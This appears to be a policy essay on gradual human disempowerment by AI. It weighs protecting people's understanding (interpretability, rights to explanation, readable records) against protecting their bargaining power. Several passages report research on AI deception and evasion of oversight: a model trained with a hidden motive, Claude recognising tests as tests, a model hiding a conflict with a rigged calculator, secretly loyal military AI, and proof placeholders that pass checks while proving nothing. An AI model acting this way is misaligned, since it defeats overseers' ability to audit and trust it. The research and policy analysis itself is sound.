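# Policies against human disempowerment: protecting understanding or protecting bargaining power

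## Two accounts of how people lose influence, and what each asks policy to protect

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose influence over their societies little by little as artificial intelligence takes over the work of running them. Disempowerment here means a lasting loss of people's ability to command resources or influence the outcomes that shape their lives. In this scenario, companies, ministries and broadcasters hand over one task after another because AI does it better or more cheaply. Each handover looks sensible to the people who approve it, but after enough of them the public can no longer steer the result. This could happen without the sudden event imagined in older accounts of AI catastrophe, in which an AI system escapes its makers and seizes power.

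Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave the hypothesis its best-known form. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, but that nothing guarantees this. People keep these systems in line partly through explicit control, by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also stay in line because they depend on human work and thought, which Kulveit and colleagues call implicit alignment. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to want healthy, educated, employed citizens, whatever its ministers think of them. One that relies on conscripts risks their refusing to fire on a crowd. Nobody designed these dependencies as safeguards, and they are easy to overlook because no large society has yet had to do without them.

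If machines replace the taxpayers and the conscripts, the implicit part disappears. The explicit part weakens too. A person without wages has little to spend, and elections give voters little control over an administration whose staff, information and revenue all come from elsewhere. AI may also pursue existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. The systems also affect one another. Money buys influence over regulation, which brings in more money, so people cannot count on the state to correct what goes wrong in the economy. The outcome could be relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, or absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

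Critics dispute different links in this chain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume unhindered technological progress, which is unlikely because technology develops inside a wider society. This objection concerns how far and how fast the process runs more than whether the mechanism exists. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sceptical reply, considers the point that states lose a reason to look after citizens whose labour has no value. But it finds no clear way for the heads of states and AI companies to lose power as well, unless the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. On that reading, the danger is that a few people hold most of the power. The difference may matter less than it seems to everyone else, since citizens whose consent nobody needs are badly placed whether an oligarch or software governs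 them.

Kulveit and colleagues list remedies that fit two different accounts of how people lose influence. They want AI systems to produce outputs that people can understand, and they suggest measuring the complexity of legislation as a warning sign. Those proposals make sense if people are losing influence because they cannot follow what is going on. Progressive taxes on AI revenue and tools that help people bargain make more sense if people can follow events well enough but have lost the means to insist on anything. Mandatory human oversight could fit either account, since overseers need both to understand what they are overseeing and to be able to stop it.

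A mixed list of measures is fine in a paper that mainly describes a danger, but it is a problem for a legislature with limited time and money. The measures rest on different explanations of how people lose influence, and one that works under the first explanation may do nothing under the second.

### The comprehension account

On the comprehension account, people lose influence because they no longer understand the systems that affect them. The computer scientist Andrew Critch gave a strong version of this account in a 2020 survey of AI research fields and their value for preventing catastrophe.

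The argument is strong because it starts from favourable assumptions. Suppose researchers learn to make powerful AI systems do what their individual users want. Critch expects economic, social and political pressure to push developers to sell such systems instead of hoarding them, so that they spread widely. In this scenario, no tyrant has shut anyone out, and many people have capable AI working for them. Yet these systems, each serving a different owner, act on one another and change everyone's surroundings, which makes society much harder to follow. Critch doubts that making each system more loyal to its user would help. Unless people work very hard to maintain "a degree of simplicity and legibility" in society's overall structure, they will struggle to keep up with important international developments and lose much of their ability to hold the world economy accountable for their happiness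 and existence.

Complexity leads to lost influence by weakening accountability. To hold a company or a ministry to account, somebody has to know what it did, connect the act to a harm, and find the person responsible. Voters who can do none of this can still vote, but they don't know how to use their vote to hold anyone to account.

To make matters worse, Critch expects events to move too quickly for people to follow, so that an "algorithmic government" will have to monitor an algorithmic society. This is a problem for the account because people would then understand their society only through machines whose answers they would need to check. Critch recognizes this, and calls it a terrible idea to leave future AI systems to work out how to combine many people's preferences into a decision. People would then be poorly placed to judge the results, so they have to do the groundwork themselves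 first.

All of this is a forecast without measurements behind it. Critch believes that people can and should make the global structure of society more legible, but leaves the reasons for another article. Elsewhere in the same survey, Critch expects that humanity will probably never consciously grasp everything its AI systems are doing. So the workable goal is for enough people to understand enough to tell when something has gone wrong.

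A government persuaded by this account would protect people's ability to see and judge what AI systems and institutions do. It would support interpretability, which is research that explains an AI model's behaviour from its internal workings. Critch values this research partly for a political reason, which is that a company can more easily dismiss a public demand as impossible when the technique for meeting it is ten years away than when it already exists. The government might also pass legibility requirements, which are rules that make systems or institutions understandable to the people they affect or to those who oversee them. Because an agency can be opaque even when the model it uses is fully transparent, the government would also care about scrutability, which is how easily outsiders can understand an institution's decisions and identify who is responsible for them.

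### The leverage account

On the leverage account, people lose influence because powerful actors no longer need their work, taxes, military service or consent. People might understand their situation perfectly and still lack leverage, which is the ability to make a powerful actor worse off by withholding something it needs or blocking something it wants.

In The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that states, corporations and bureaucracies look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in taxes or profits, and they affect who stays in power by voting or credibly threatening revolt. A country that depends on productive citizens for its income earns back what it spends on good schools, roads and courts. AI that replaces human labour ends that return. A common reply is that some jobs, such as teaching, will stay human because customers want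 them to. Drago and Laine accept that parents will still want human teachers, but argue that nobody with money will have a reason to fund the schools.

Their argument is named after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with diverse economies. Their most instructive comparison, taken from Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, is between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each country had natural resource income slightly above $8,000 per head between 1995 and 2014, and each had lived under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small entourage kept the wealth.

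Since similar incomes came with such different results, oil money alone cannot determine how a ruler treats people. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they fear for their own survival, and they apply this explanation to Oman in particular. This fits the leverage account better than the oil comparison alone does, because subjects could still threaten the sultan even though he did not need their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that the same threat would work against a state with advanced AI, which could detect plots early and put down an uprising with autonomous drones.

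Among Drago and Laine's other cases, Norway, whose oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, escaped the resource curse through a stable democracy and a competent bureaucracy that it had before it found oil. That supports their view that institutions can withstand the curse if they are already good. The Democratic Republic of Congo is a weaker example. It has over $24 trillion of untapped minerals, and an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Existing mines supply about a third of state revenue, but the untapped minerals cannot have freed the government from relying on taxpayers. The World Bank passage that Drago and Laine quote cites conflict, political upheaval and authoritarian rule.

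They expect the AI version to be worse. Oil runs out, and an oil state still needs people to run its army and ministries, whereas AI keeps improving and could take over those jobs too. They would see it as a sign of the curse if ordinary countries' budgets came to depend on AI companies the way Norway's and Saudi Arabia's depend on oil, which supplies about 30% and 75% of their government revenue. For comparison, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average government's revenue in 2022 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Taxing AI revenue, as Kulveit and colleagues propose, would add to this dependence. The tax can pay for people's living, but the better it works, the less the state needs anyone except the AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues themselves warn that redistribution shifts the burden onto the state.

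Drago and Laine acknowledge that this outcome is not certain, since cultures and institutions have inertia and incentives influence behavior without determining it. Technology has also shifted leverage in both directions before. In another chapter of The Intelligence Curse, they describe how scarce bronze armed a small chariot-riding elite, whereas iron later armed mass infantry, after which power spread and economic inequality fell.

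Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models the idea as a bargain between humanity and AI over one unit of resources. Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool without goals of its own, the second party is whoever controls it. People's leverage can come from the AI side's dependence on what they supply and from their ability to impose costs on it if bargaining fails.

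In the hard case, the AI side depends on people for nothing and cares nothing for their welfare. Let x be the share of resources that would leave people exactly as well off as they were before AI, and let γ be the fraction of its full output that the AI side would lose in a breakdown. A bargain that leaves people better off than before AI exists only if x < γ, because the AI side will never concede more than it would lose in a breakdown. Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands. People then need a tenth of the resources to be as well off as before, so to end up better off they must be able to make the AI side lose more than a tenth of its output. Any fixed amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction of that output as it grows, so Mohseni expects this kind of leverage to fade. Mohseni assumes this fading in the model and defends the assumption separately, but does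 prove within the model that a bargain can be peaceful and acceptable to both parties and still leave people worse off than they were before AI.

What this account asks policy to protect is bargaining power, and that can rest on several things:

- Indispensability is the condition of being needed, so that withdrawing one's work does real damage. Drago and Laine's own programme relies heavily on technology that keeps people economically relevant.
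- Legislated indispensability is a weaker relative. Here a person is needed only because a law or contract requires a human, as with a compulsory pilot in a plane that flies itself, and whoever can change the law can end it.
- An ownership stake is a claim on the income from AI capital, which may or may not carry votes.
- A control right is the power to decide how to use an asset or run an organisation. Many members of pension funds have a claim on a company's income and no say in what it does.
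- A veto point is a place in a decision process where a person or body can stop the decision.

An AI representative is a system that advises one person or acts for that person's interests. It could help protect the person's understanding by explaining a contract, or their bargaining power by negotiating its terms.

### Hadshar's three pathways

Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 problem profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, covers both mechanisms and adds AI-enabled power grabs, in which a few people use AI to seize an existing institution, for instance through military systems that are secretly loyal to them. The leverage account falls mostly within the profile's economic pathway, in which economic forces may make some actors rich enough to bypass institutions or leave governments with no financial reason to serve their voters. The comprehension account falls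 mostly within epistemic interference, which is damage to people's ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interests. Critch describes a society that becomes impossible to understand without anyone intending it, while Hadshar puts more emphasis on deliberate sabotage and also expects powerful people to hide what they do and run persuasion campaigns.

The pathways reinforce one another. Wealth buys political influence, and confused people are slow to resist. In one scenario that Hadshar describes, Americans still vote, but biased AI systems shape the choice of candidates, and voters, who all live on state payments, elect whoever offers the most. A handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, while voters are getting richer and happily go along. It would be hard to tell whether these voters had lost influence through ignorance or weakness.

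When 80,000 Hours asked Hadshar in December 2025 which area deserves priority, Hadshar leaned towards "the epistemic stuff because it's more cross-cutting". Better public understanding would help people resist power grabs and economic domination, and would also help with other problems from AI. Hadshar's examples include AI tools for fact-checking and forecasting, and public tools that help courts and civil society make sense of events.

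Hadshar's preference is about which remedies help in the most scenarios, and those remedies may not address the main cause, so it isn't an endorsement of the comprehension account. In the same interview, Hadshar calls the loss of ordinary people's leverage the main source of the worry about concentrated power. The written profile adds that epistemic interference alone would probably not produce extreme concentration, and that strikes and uprisings lose their force once machines do the work and the fighting. Hadshar also holds this preference loosely, and warns that a tool that helps citizens coordinate would also help people who are planning a coup. The case for cross-cutting remedies holds only while people who understand a power grab can still do something about it.

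### Three questions for any policy

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Among other things, this requires a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, with enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The loop can break in different places. Imagine two towns, Alder and Birch, where AI runs the water utility. Alder's residents can find out exactly what their utility is doing and why, but they cannot change it, so their loop fails at intervention. Birch's residents have a switch that shuts their utility down, but their loop fails at sensing because they cannot tell a poisoned reservoir from a faulty gauge.

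A policy can be tested by whether it changes the variable the account names. For the comprehension account, that variable is what people actually understand. For the leverage account, it is what a powerful actor stands to lose by ignoring them. If Birch makes its utility publish a million lines of logs, disclosure increases but understanding does not. If Alder sets up a citizens' panel that may only advise, the utility has no more to lose by ignoring people than it did before.

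*Would the policy still help if the other account were true?* Better explanations would inform Alder's residents about decisions they still could not change, and a second switch would do nothing for Birch. An alarm that residents can read and trust would help Birch a great deal, because it would make the existing switch usable. In Alder, the same alarm would only warn residents of dangers they could not prevent. Whether a policy helps therefore depends partly on what people already have, and a measure that looks useless alone may be valuable when combined with another.

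Each policy may be weakened by the process it is meant to guard against. As the utility's software grows more complicated, Birch's alarm may come to depend on another AI system that no resident can check. If the utility starts to earn most of its money from data centres and hardly any from households, its owners will have less reason to accept the town's shutdown switch and more money to lobby for its removal. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own list when they concede that limits on AI's influence are mostly stopgaps.

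## Understanding AI systems: interpretability and rights to an explanation

If people are losing influence because they cannot follow the systems around them, a government can try to make those systems easier to follow. For AI, its two main options are to fund research into what happens inside the models and to require organisations that use a model to explain their decisions to the people affected. These options are meant to help different people understand different things. Public records and audits do a similar job for institutions.

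### Looking inside a model

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what they do, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Interpretability researchers study models' internal workings instead.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its next word from them. Nobody can read these numbers directly, and the model's basic units, its neurons, are hard to label because a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. To get around this, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, trained a more readable stand-in for parts of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The stand-in has 30 million features, units that often correspond to one recognisable concept, such as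 Texas. The researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it.

They then trace how the features combine. For a given prompt, they draw a graph of which features influenced which others, remove those that hardly affected the answer, and group related ones by hand. Since the graph describes the stand-in, it is only a hypothesis about the real model. They test it by turning some features up or down in the real model and seeing whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

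In one case, the researchers gave the model a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it completed the sentence with Austin. The graph showed the Dallas features activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer, alongside a more direct shortcut. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model gave other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it gave Sacramento. That result is hard to explain unless the model was using an intermediate step about the state.

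The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful cases reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that they chose their published examples from these cases. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) covers 57 mistakes that models made on tests of instruction-following, coding and mathematics, with detailed graphs for 23 of them. There were some patterns in which layers of the model mattered, but the mistakes did not fall into clearly separate groups, so regulators cannot yet feed incident reports into a program and get back a list of causes.

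A newer tool describes a model's activations in ordinary prose. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one copy of a model turns an activation into a description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The idea is that a description can only do this if it captures much of what the activation encodes.

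Anthropic tried the tool on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and an AI auditor had to identify the motive behind them. Without access to the training data, auditors succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. Because auditors with the tool still failed in at least 85% of attempts, a regulator could use such a tool to find problems but could not treat an audit that found nothing as evidence that a model was safe.

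The descriptions can also be false. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that the descriptions misstate what is in the text the model is reading at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Anyone can catch those errors by looking at the text, but there is no equivalent check for a false claim about the model's reasoning, so the researchers look for recurring themes and confirm them by other methods. This worked when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, and the team then found faulty training data that paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language.

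Researchers disagree about how much interpretability research can achieve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team, which long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, now gives more weight to work that could help safety within 18 months. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) proposes a more hopeful working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models. In one of Cammarata's examples, an early image model had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After ordinary design improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

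Even a partial understanding of a model's internals can be useful to a regulator. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined "unlearning" methods, which developers use to delete hazardous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a model could pass a test of its answers while still containing knowledge its developer claimed to have deleted.

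### Verifying an answer and understanding it

People can verify that an output is correct, understand why it is correct, or understand the system that produced it. Mathematical proofs written by AI show that people can do one of these without the others.

Suppose an AI system writes a 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A computer can confirm that the proof is correct, but a person reading eight hours a day, at ten seconds per line, would need about sixteen years to finish it. If the system then produced a 76,000-line version, the same person could read it in less than a month.

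Both versions of the proof would show that the theorem is true. The shorter one would give people a better chance of understanding why, although a reader can follow every line of a proof and still miss the idea behind it. Neither would show how the system found the proof or how it would behave on another task.

Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, distinguishes a proof, which is a product, from understanding, which is a capacity. Park's example is an OpenAI model's May 2026 disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians verified the argument and translated it into human mathematical language, and experts had to simplify and improve it before the field could absorb it.

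Verification also needs people who understand what the computer is checking. When one team used an automated system to write the Erdős disproof in Lean, the system filled gaps with placeholders that passed the computer's checks but proved nothing. Another team completed the Lean proof by assuming two deep results without proving them. Someone who cannot tell which theorem the file proves and what it assumes learns little from a passed check.

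A correct answer can also mislead users about how the system produced it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool they had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. Anyone could verify that answer, but a user who assumed it came from the tool would have been wrong. Further analysis suggested the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool.

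Most decisions that affect citizens are harder to verify than a sum, because nobody has a precise definition of a correct answer. Park proposes that AI systems used for consequential reasoning should have to state their decisive claims in a form that a computer can check. This could work for part of a decision. For example, a benefits office might prove that its software applied the income limit exactly as written. But Park accepts that a valid proof can rest on false premises, and many claimants complain that the office has the wrong figure for their income.

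People sometimes trust what they don't understand. *The Legibility Problem* (Carter) points out that chess players learn from engines whose moves they often cannot explain, and that millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. The philosopher Joseph Raz similarly argued that people can judge an authority by its track record without following its reasoning. But *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) notes that Raz limits this to cases where people can evaluate the authority's performance for themselves. A chess game has a clear result, but when a bank refuses a loan, neither the bank nor the applicant ever learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

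An applicant refused by a bank needs to know why, in enough detail to spot a wrong fact or an unfair rule. A map of the model's features would not help. A regulator has more reason to want one, because it has to judge how a system will behave in cases nobody has seen yet. Tests help only if the model behaves the same way outside them. Anthropic's description tool found signs that Claude recognised a standard coding test as a test on 26% of its problems, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations in the sample. A regulator could not learn this from the answers alone.

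### Legal rights to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people rights when software alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. They can usually contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. They can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether that phrase entitles people to an explanation of the decision in their own case, partly because the GDPR mentions such an explanation only in its non-binding preamble.

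The EU Court of Justice largely settled the question in February 2025, in a case against the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used their personal data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the two sides' interests.

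A company can meet part of this standard without any progress in interpretability. For example, it can test whether a higher income would have changed the result by raising the income figure and running the model again. But many different changes might have reversed the decision, and the company chooses which of them to mention.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act extends the right to many decisions in which a person makes the final choice but relies on a "high-risk" AI system, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The article excludes AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, including the water supply, so residents of the imaginary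 towns of Alder and Birch could not use it to ask about those components.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules that classify systems as high-risk, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses that Article 86 covers. If those rules start to apply after Article 86 does, people may struggle to show that its right to an explanation covers their case.

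Both laws deal with one decision about one person at a time, whereas Critch is concerned about many AI systems interacting. Every bank could send accurate letters to all its customers without anyone noticing that the banks' models had begun to react to each other.

### Why people might be owed an explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), defends such a right by asking what people need in order to look after themselves inside large institutions. In outline, the argument runs:

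1. Employers, welfare offices and similar institutions make decisions that shape people's lives, and people often cannot avoid dealing with them.
2. People therefore have a strong interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and pursue them within the institution.
3. This requires some knowledge of how the institution decides. People need it beforehand to plan, and afterwards to challenge mistakes.
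4. If institutions can provide this knowledge at a reasonable cost, people have a right to it.

One objection to the third step is that people often succeed without understanding much. A defendant with a good lawyer may win without grasping the rules of evidence. This suggests that an explanation can sometimes go to a representative, as long as the person can find one they trust. The fourth step is harder to defend where the most accurate system is also the most opaque, because many patients would choose a better diagnosis over one that a doctor could explain.

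Another philosopher, Seth Lazar, argues that those who run automated systems already exercise power over people through them, by helping to determine what people may know, what they may have and what options they will get (reported in Abiri 2026, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*). This power ought to be legitimate, and people cannot tell whether it is without being given reasons. The organisations that design and deploy these systems therefore owe the public enough of an explanation for a reasonable person to judge whether they are being governed legitimately. On this argument, a borrower who got the loan is also owed an explanation.

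Abiri accepts that explaining every output may be impossible, and suggests that an organisation could instead publish stable principles for what its system will and will not do, send short letters giving reasons when the stakes are high, and offer a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. Abiri also distinguishes systems that are opaque because they are complex from those that are opaque because a company keeps them secret. Interpretability can help people understand complex systems, but getting companies to disclose what they keep secret requires a law like the one the court applied to Dun & Bradstreet.

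Lazar's argument assumes that the decision has reasons an ordinary person could follow. Rost doubts that this would be true of a system far more capable than the people it governs, and concludes that the problem needs new political theory because better institutions could not solve it. A government could also conclude, more simply, that it should not give such a system authority over people.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

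Abiri cites research showing that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when authorities explain them clearly. That is reassuring if the decisions are sound, but clear explanations of wrong decisions may only make people less likely to object.

Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested how explanations and sources affect people's reliance on language models in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). In a controlled experiment, 308 people answered questions with the help of a model. Its responses were sometimes wrong, and came with or without explanations and sources. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, including the incorrect ones. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

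In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's judgments became more accurate.

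Understanding a model better does not necessarily solve this. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 participants, many of whom predicted apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Some saw exactly how the model calculated its prices, and others saw only the results. When the visible model was simple, people became better at predicting its output. But seeing the calculation made people worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. This is a problem for the comprehension account, because participants who understood the model better were less able to correct it.

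Explanations have helped more when they made the AI's answers easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. When the mazes were hard, explanations that highlighted the route made people less likely to accept wrong answers. Checking a highlighted route for walls takes much less work than solving the maze.

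This suggests that a refusal letter is more useful if it gives a reason the customer can check against a bank statement, such as "You missed two payments in March", rather than "Your score reflects a combination of behavioural factors". The comparison with real decisions is imperfect, since the participants were advised by an AI and had little at stake. Someone who has lost their benefits has a strong motive to look for errors, and knows facts about their own life that the benefits office does not have.

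### The three questions applied

The experiments give reason to doubt that either policy increases understanding just by producing explanations. Interpretability mainly increases understanding among a small group of specialists, many of them at AI companies, because, as Park notes, outsiders have limited access to the most capable models. A right to an explanation can reach millions of people, but may make them more confident in a decision without helping them understand it. A regulator could test this by planting errors in sample case files, showing volunteers a bank's standard explanation letters, and counting how many errors they catch.

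If the leverage account were true, explanations would help only where people could act on them. By that standard, the GDPR is better than a duty to explain alone, because it also lets people contest a decision, which helps as long as companies still have to obey the courts. Interpretability could also help people find a secret loyalty in military AI, the danger in one of Hadshar's power-grab scenarios. That task resembles the one Anthropic set its auditors. Finding such a loyalty could prevent a coup if someone still had the power to keep the system out of service.

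Both policies could also weaken as AI does more of the explaining. Anthropic's description tool uses copies of a model to explain that same model, and it takes too much computation to run over every word of a long transcript. A regulator that relied on it would need another way to check its descriptions. Companies can also use AI to write refusal letters that are more persuasive but no more accurate. A right to an explanation will remain most effective where the letter has to name specific facts, because people can check those against their own records without AI.

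## Understanding institutions: disclosure, simplicity and readable records

A refusal letter can explain one decision without explaining how the office that sent it works. Several AI models, caseworkers and contractors may share the work there, under many internal rules. Someone who understood all of an agency's models might still not know how the agency reached a decision or who should answer for it. The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo notes in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) that US federal agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI by April 2026 and classed 445 of them as high-impact.

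### Why capable agencies become hard to oversee

Caputo argues that American government has been caught in a "capability-accountability trap" since 1887, when Congress created its first modern regulatory agency to deal with the railways. New technology creates problems that only expert agencies can handle, but the experts' decisions become too complicated for judges, members of Congress and the public to follow or correct. A government can make its agencies simpler, but then they handle the original problem less well.

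On this argument, capability and accountability conflict because complexity makes agencies harder to scrutinize. If outsiders could easily understand complicated decisions, a government could have both. An institution can also make it clear who is responsible for a decision without making the reasons for it clearer. If a president can dismiss every official at an environmental agency, voters know whom to blame for a pollution limit, but they may not know whether the limit is sensible.

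Courts have mostly coped with complexity by checking procedure. A judge who cannot assess a pollution model can still check that the agency kept a record, gave reasons and answered objections. During deliberations on a 1984 emissions case, Supreme Court Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

Each procedural requirement makes sense alone, but together they can defeat their purpose. The Environmental Protection Agency recently took three years to change one number in its air-quality standard for fine particles, and its staff had to process 700,000 public comments. The law requires a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose, but the agency wrote a 200-page preamble. Caputo explains that agencies write such documents to survive lawsuits, so they give most attention to comments from companies that might sue. Anyone may read the record,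 but its length favours those who can pay someone to read it, so a construction company with lawyers has more influence over the rule than children with asthma who will breathe the air.

The example shows that a government can disclose a great deal without becoming easier to understand. It doesn't prove that a shorter procedure would have informed the public better. Some of those pages presumably answer real scientific objections, and an agency that could leave them out could also leave out its weak evidence.

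### Three legal devices for agencies that use AI

Caputo aims to move complexity in government to places where specialists can test it, rather than remove it, and to give judges and the public something simpler to look at. A judge who cannot tell whether a model of air pollution uses the right settings can still tell whether anyone checked the model before the agency relied on it.

The first device is a dossier on each AI system that an agency relies on to make rules or decide cases. It would describe the system's role, including how often staff overrule it, and where its data came from. It would report error rates for different groups of people, attempts to make the system fail, and every later change to the system. It would name the officials responsible and list anything the supplier refuses to reveal. The dossier would be part of the official record of the agency's decision, so people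 challenging that decision in court could cite any gaps in the dossier.

The second device deals with updates. Suppose a benefits agency retrains its model, and the new version gives more weight to medical evidence and less to work history. The written rules have not changed, and the approval rate may not have either, but applicants who prepared for the old version now have the wrong documents. Caputo would require the agency to revise the dossier, announce the change and explain what it expects to happen whenever an update materially changes the results, the factors behind them, the effects on particular groups or the system's basic design. If the update in effect changed the agency's rule, the agency would have to go through the formal process for amending a rule.

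Changes in results are the easiest of these to detect, because the agency can run old and new versions on the same cases and compare the decisions. Caputo suggests detecting changes in reasoning by comparing the internal activity of the two versions. That is harder, because researchers can still trace only a small part of what happens inside a model.

Under the third device, deference to audit, a court would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had completed the dossier, tested and monitored its system, and obtained independent confirmation that the system met set standards. Someone harmed by the decision could still win by pointing to a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests had missed, but a general complaint that AI is untrustworthy would fail. Caputo wants several bodies to share the auditing: units inside agencies, outside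 watchdogs such as Congress's Government Accountability Office, and a central office for the systems with the most impact.

One objection is that a dossier adds paperwork to a government that Caputo already thinks has too much. Caputo acknowledges that the proposal works only if the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of the system being overseen. That may be possible, because a single audit can cover a model that decides a million benefits claims, whereas judges hear appeals one at a time. But if a model twice as complex costs twice as much to audit, the dossier will be one more layer of procedure. Nobody will know whether it does until agencies try the proposal and publish what they spend.

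### Records that nobody can read

A dossier describes a system in general, but a judge reviewing one decision also needs a record of what happened in that case. Tallam (2026) argues in *The Khipu Problem* that an institution can keep such a record and still lose the ability to use it. Khipus are the knotted cords on which the Inca kept records, and many have outlasted the society that knew how to read them. Tallam thinks the same could happen to the logs of AI systems, and much sooner.

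Imagine a welfare office refuses a claim. A model drafted the decision, a search tool fetched the documents, another program controlled which files the model could open, and a caseworker clicked "approve". The office keeps logs of all four. Three years later, the caseworker has left and the office has replaced the search tool. An appeal judge can open every log, but cannot tell whether the caseworker thought about the claim or merely clicked, or whether the last document the tool fetched affected the decision.

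Tallam's standard for a readable record is that a reviewer can recover seven things from it without relying on the memory of anyone who was there:

- which events belonged to this decision;
- whom the system was acting for;
- what authority it had, and who gave it;
- what limits applied to what it could see and do;
- what evidence it used, what it could have used but didn't, and what it had no access to;
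- which models and software actually ran;
- what the final outcome was.

The item about evidence is easy to overlook. An ordinary log lists the files a system opened, so it would not show that the claimant's medical letter was in a folder the system had no permission to open. A judge who didn't know this might conclude that the system had considered the letter and given it little weight.

If a document is missing from a record, the office can look for it, and if a log is ambiguous, the two sides can argue about what it means. The worst case is when nobody can tell from the record which events made up the decision, because then nobody knows what to look for or argue about. Tallam recommends that a system that cannot keep a readable record of a serious action should stop or hand the case to a person. In a welfare office, the resulting delay could punish claimants for the office's own bad record-keeping,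 so paying them provisionally would be a fairer default.

Tallam does not measure how often records become unreadable, so the size of the problem is unknown. It will probably grow as organisations give more work to AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a task over many steps. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that when agents from different organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can reach. For example, a bank's agent and an insurer's agent could each keep an excellent record of their own half of a transaction, but nobody might be able to combine the two records.

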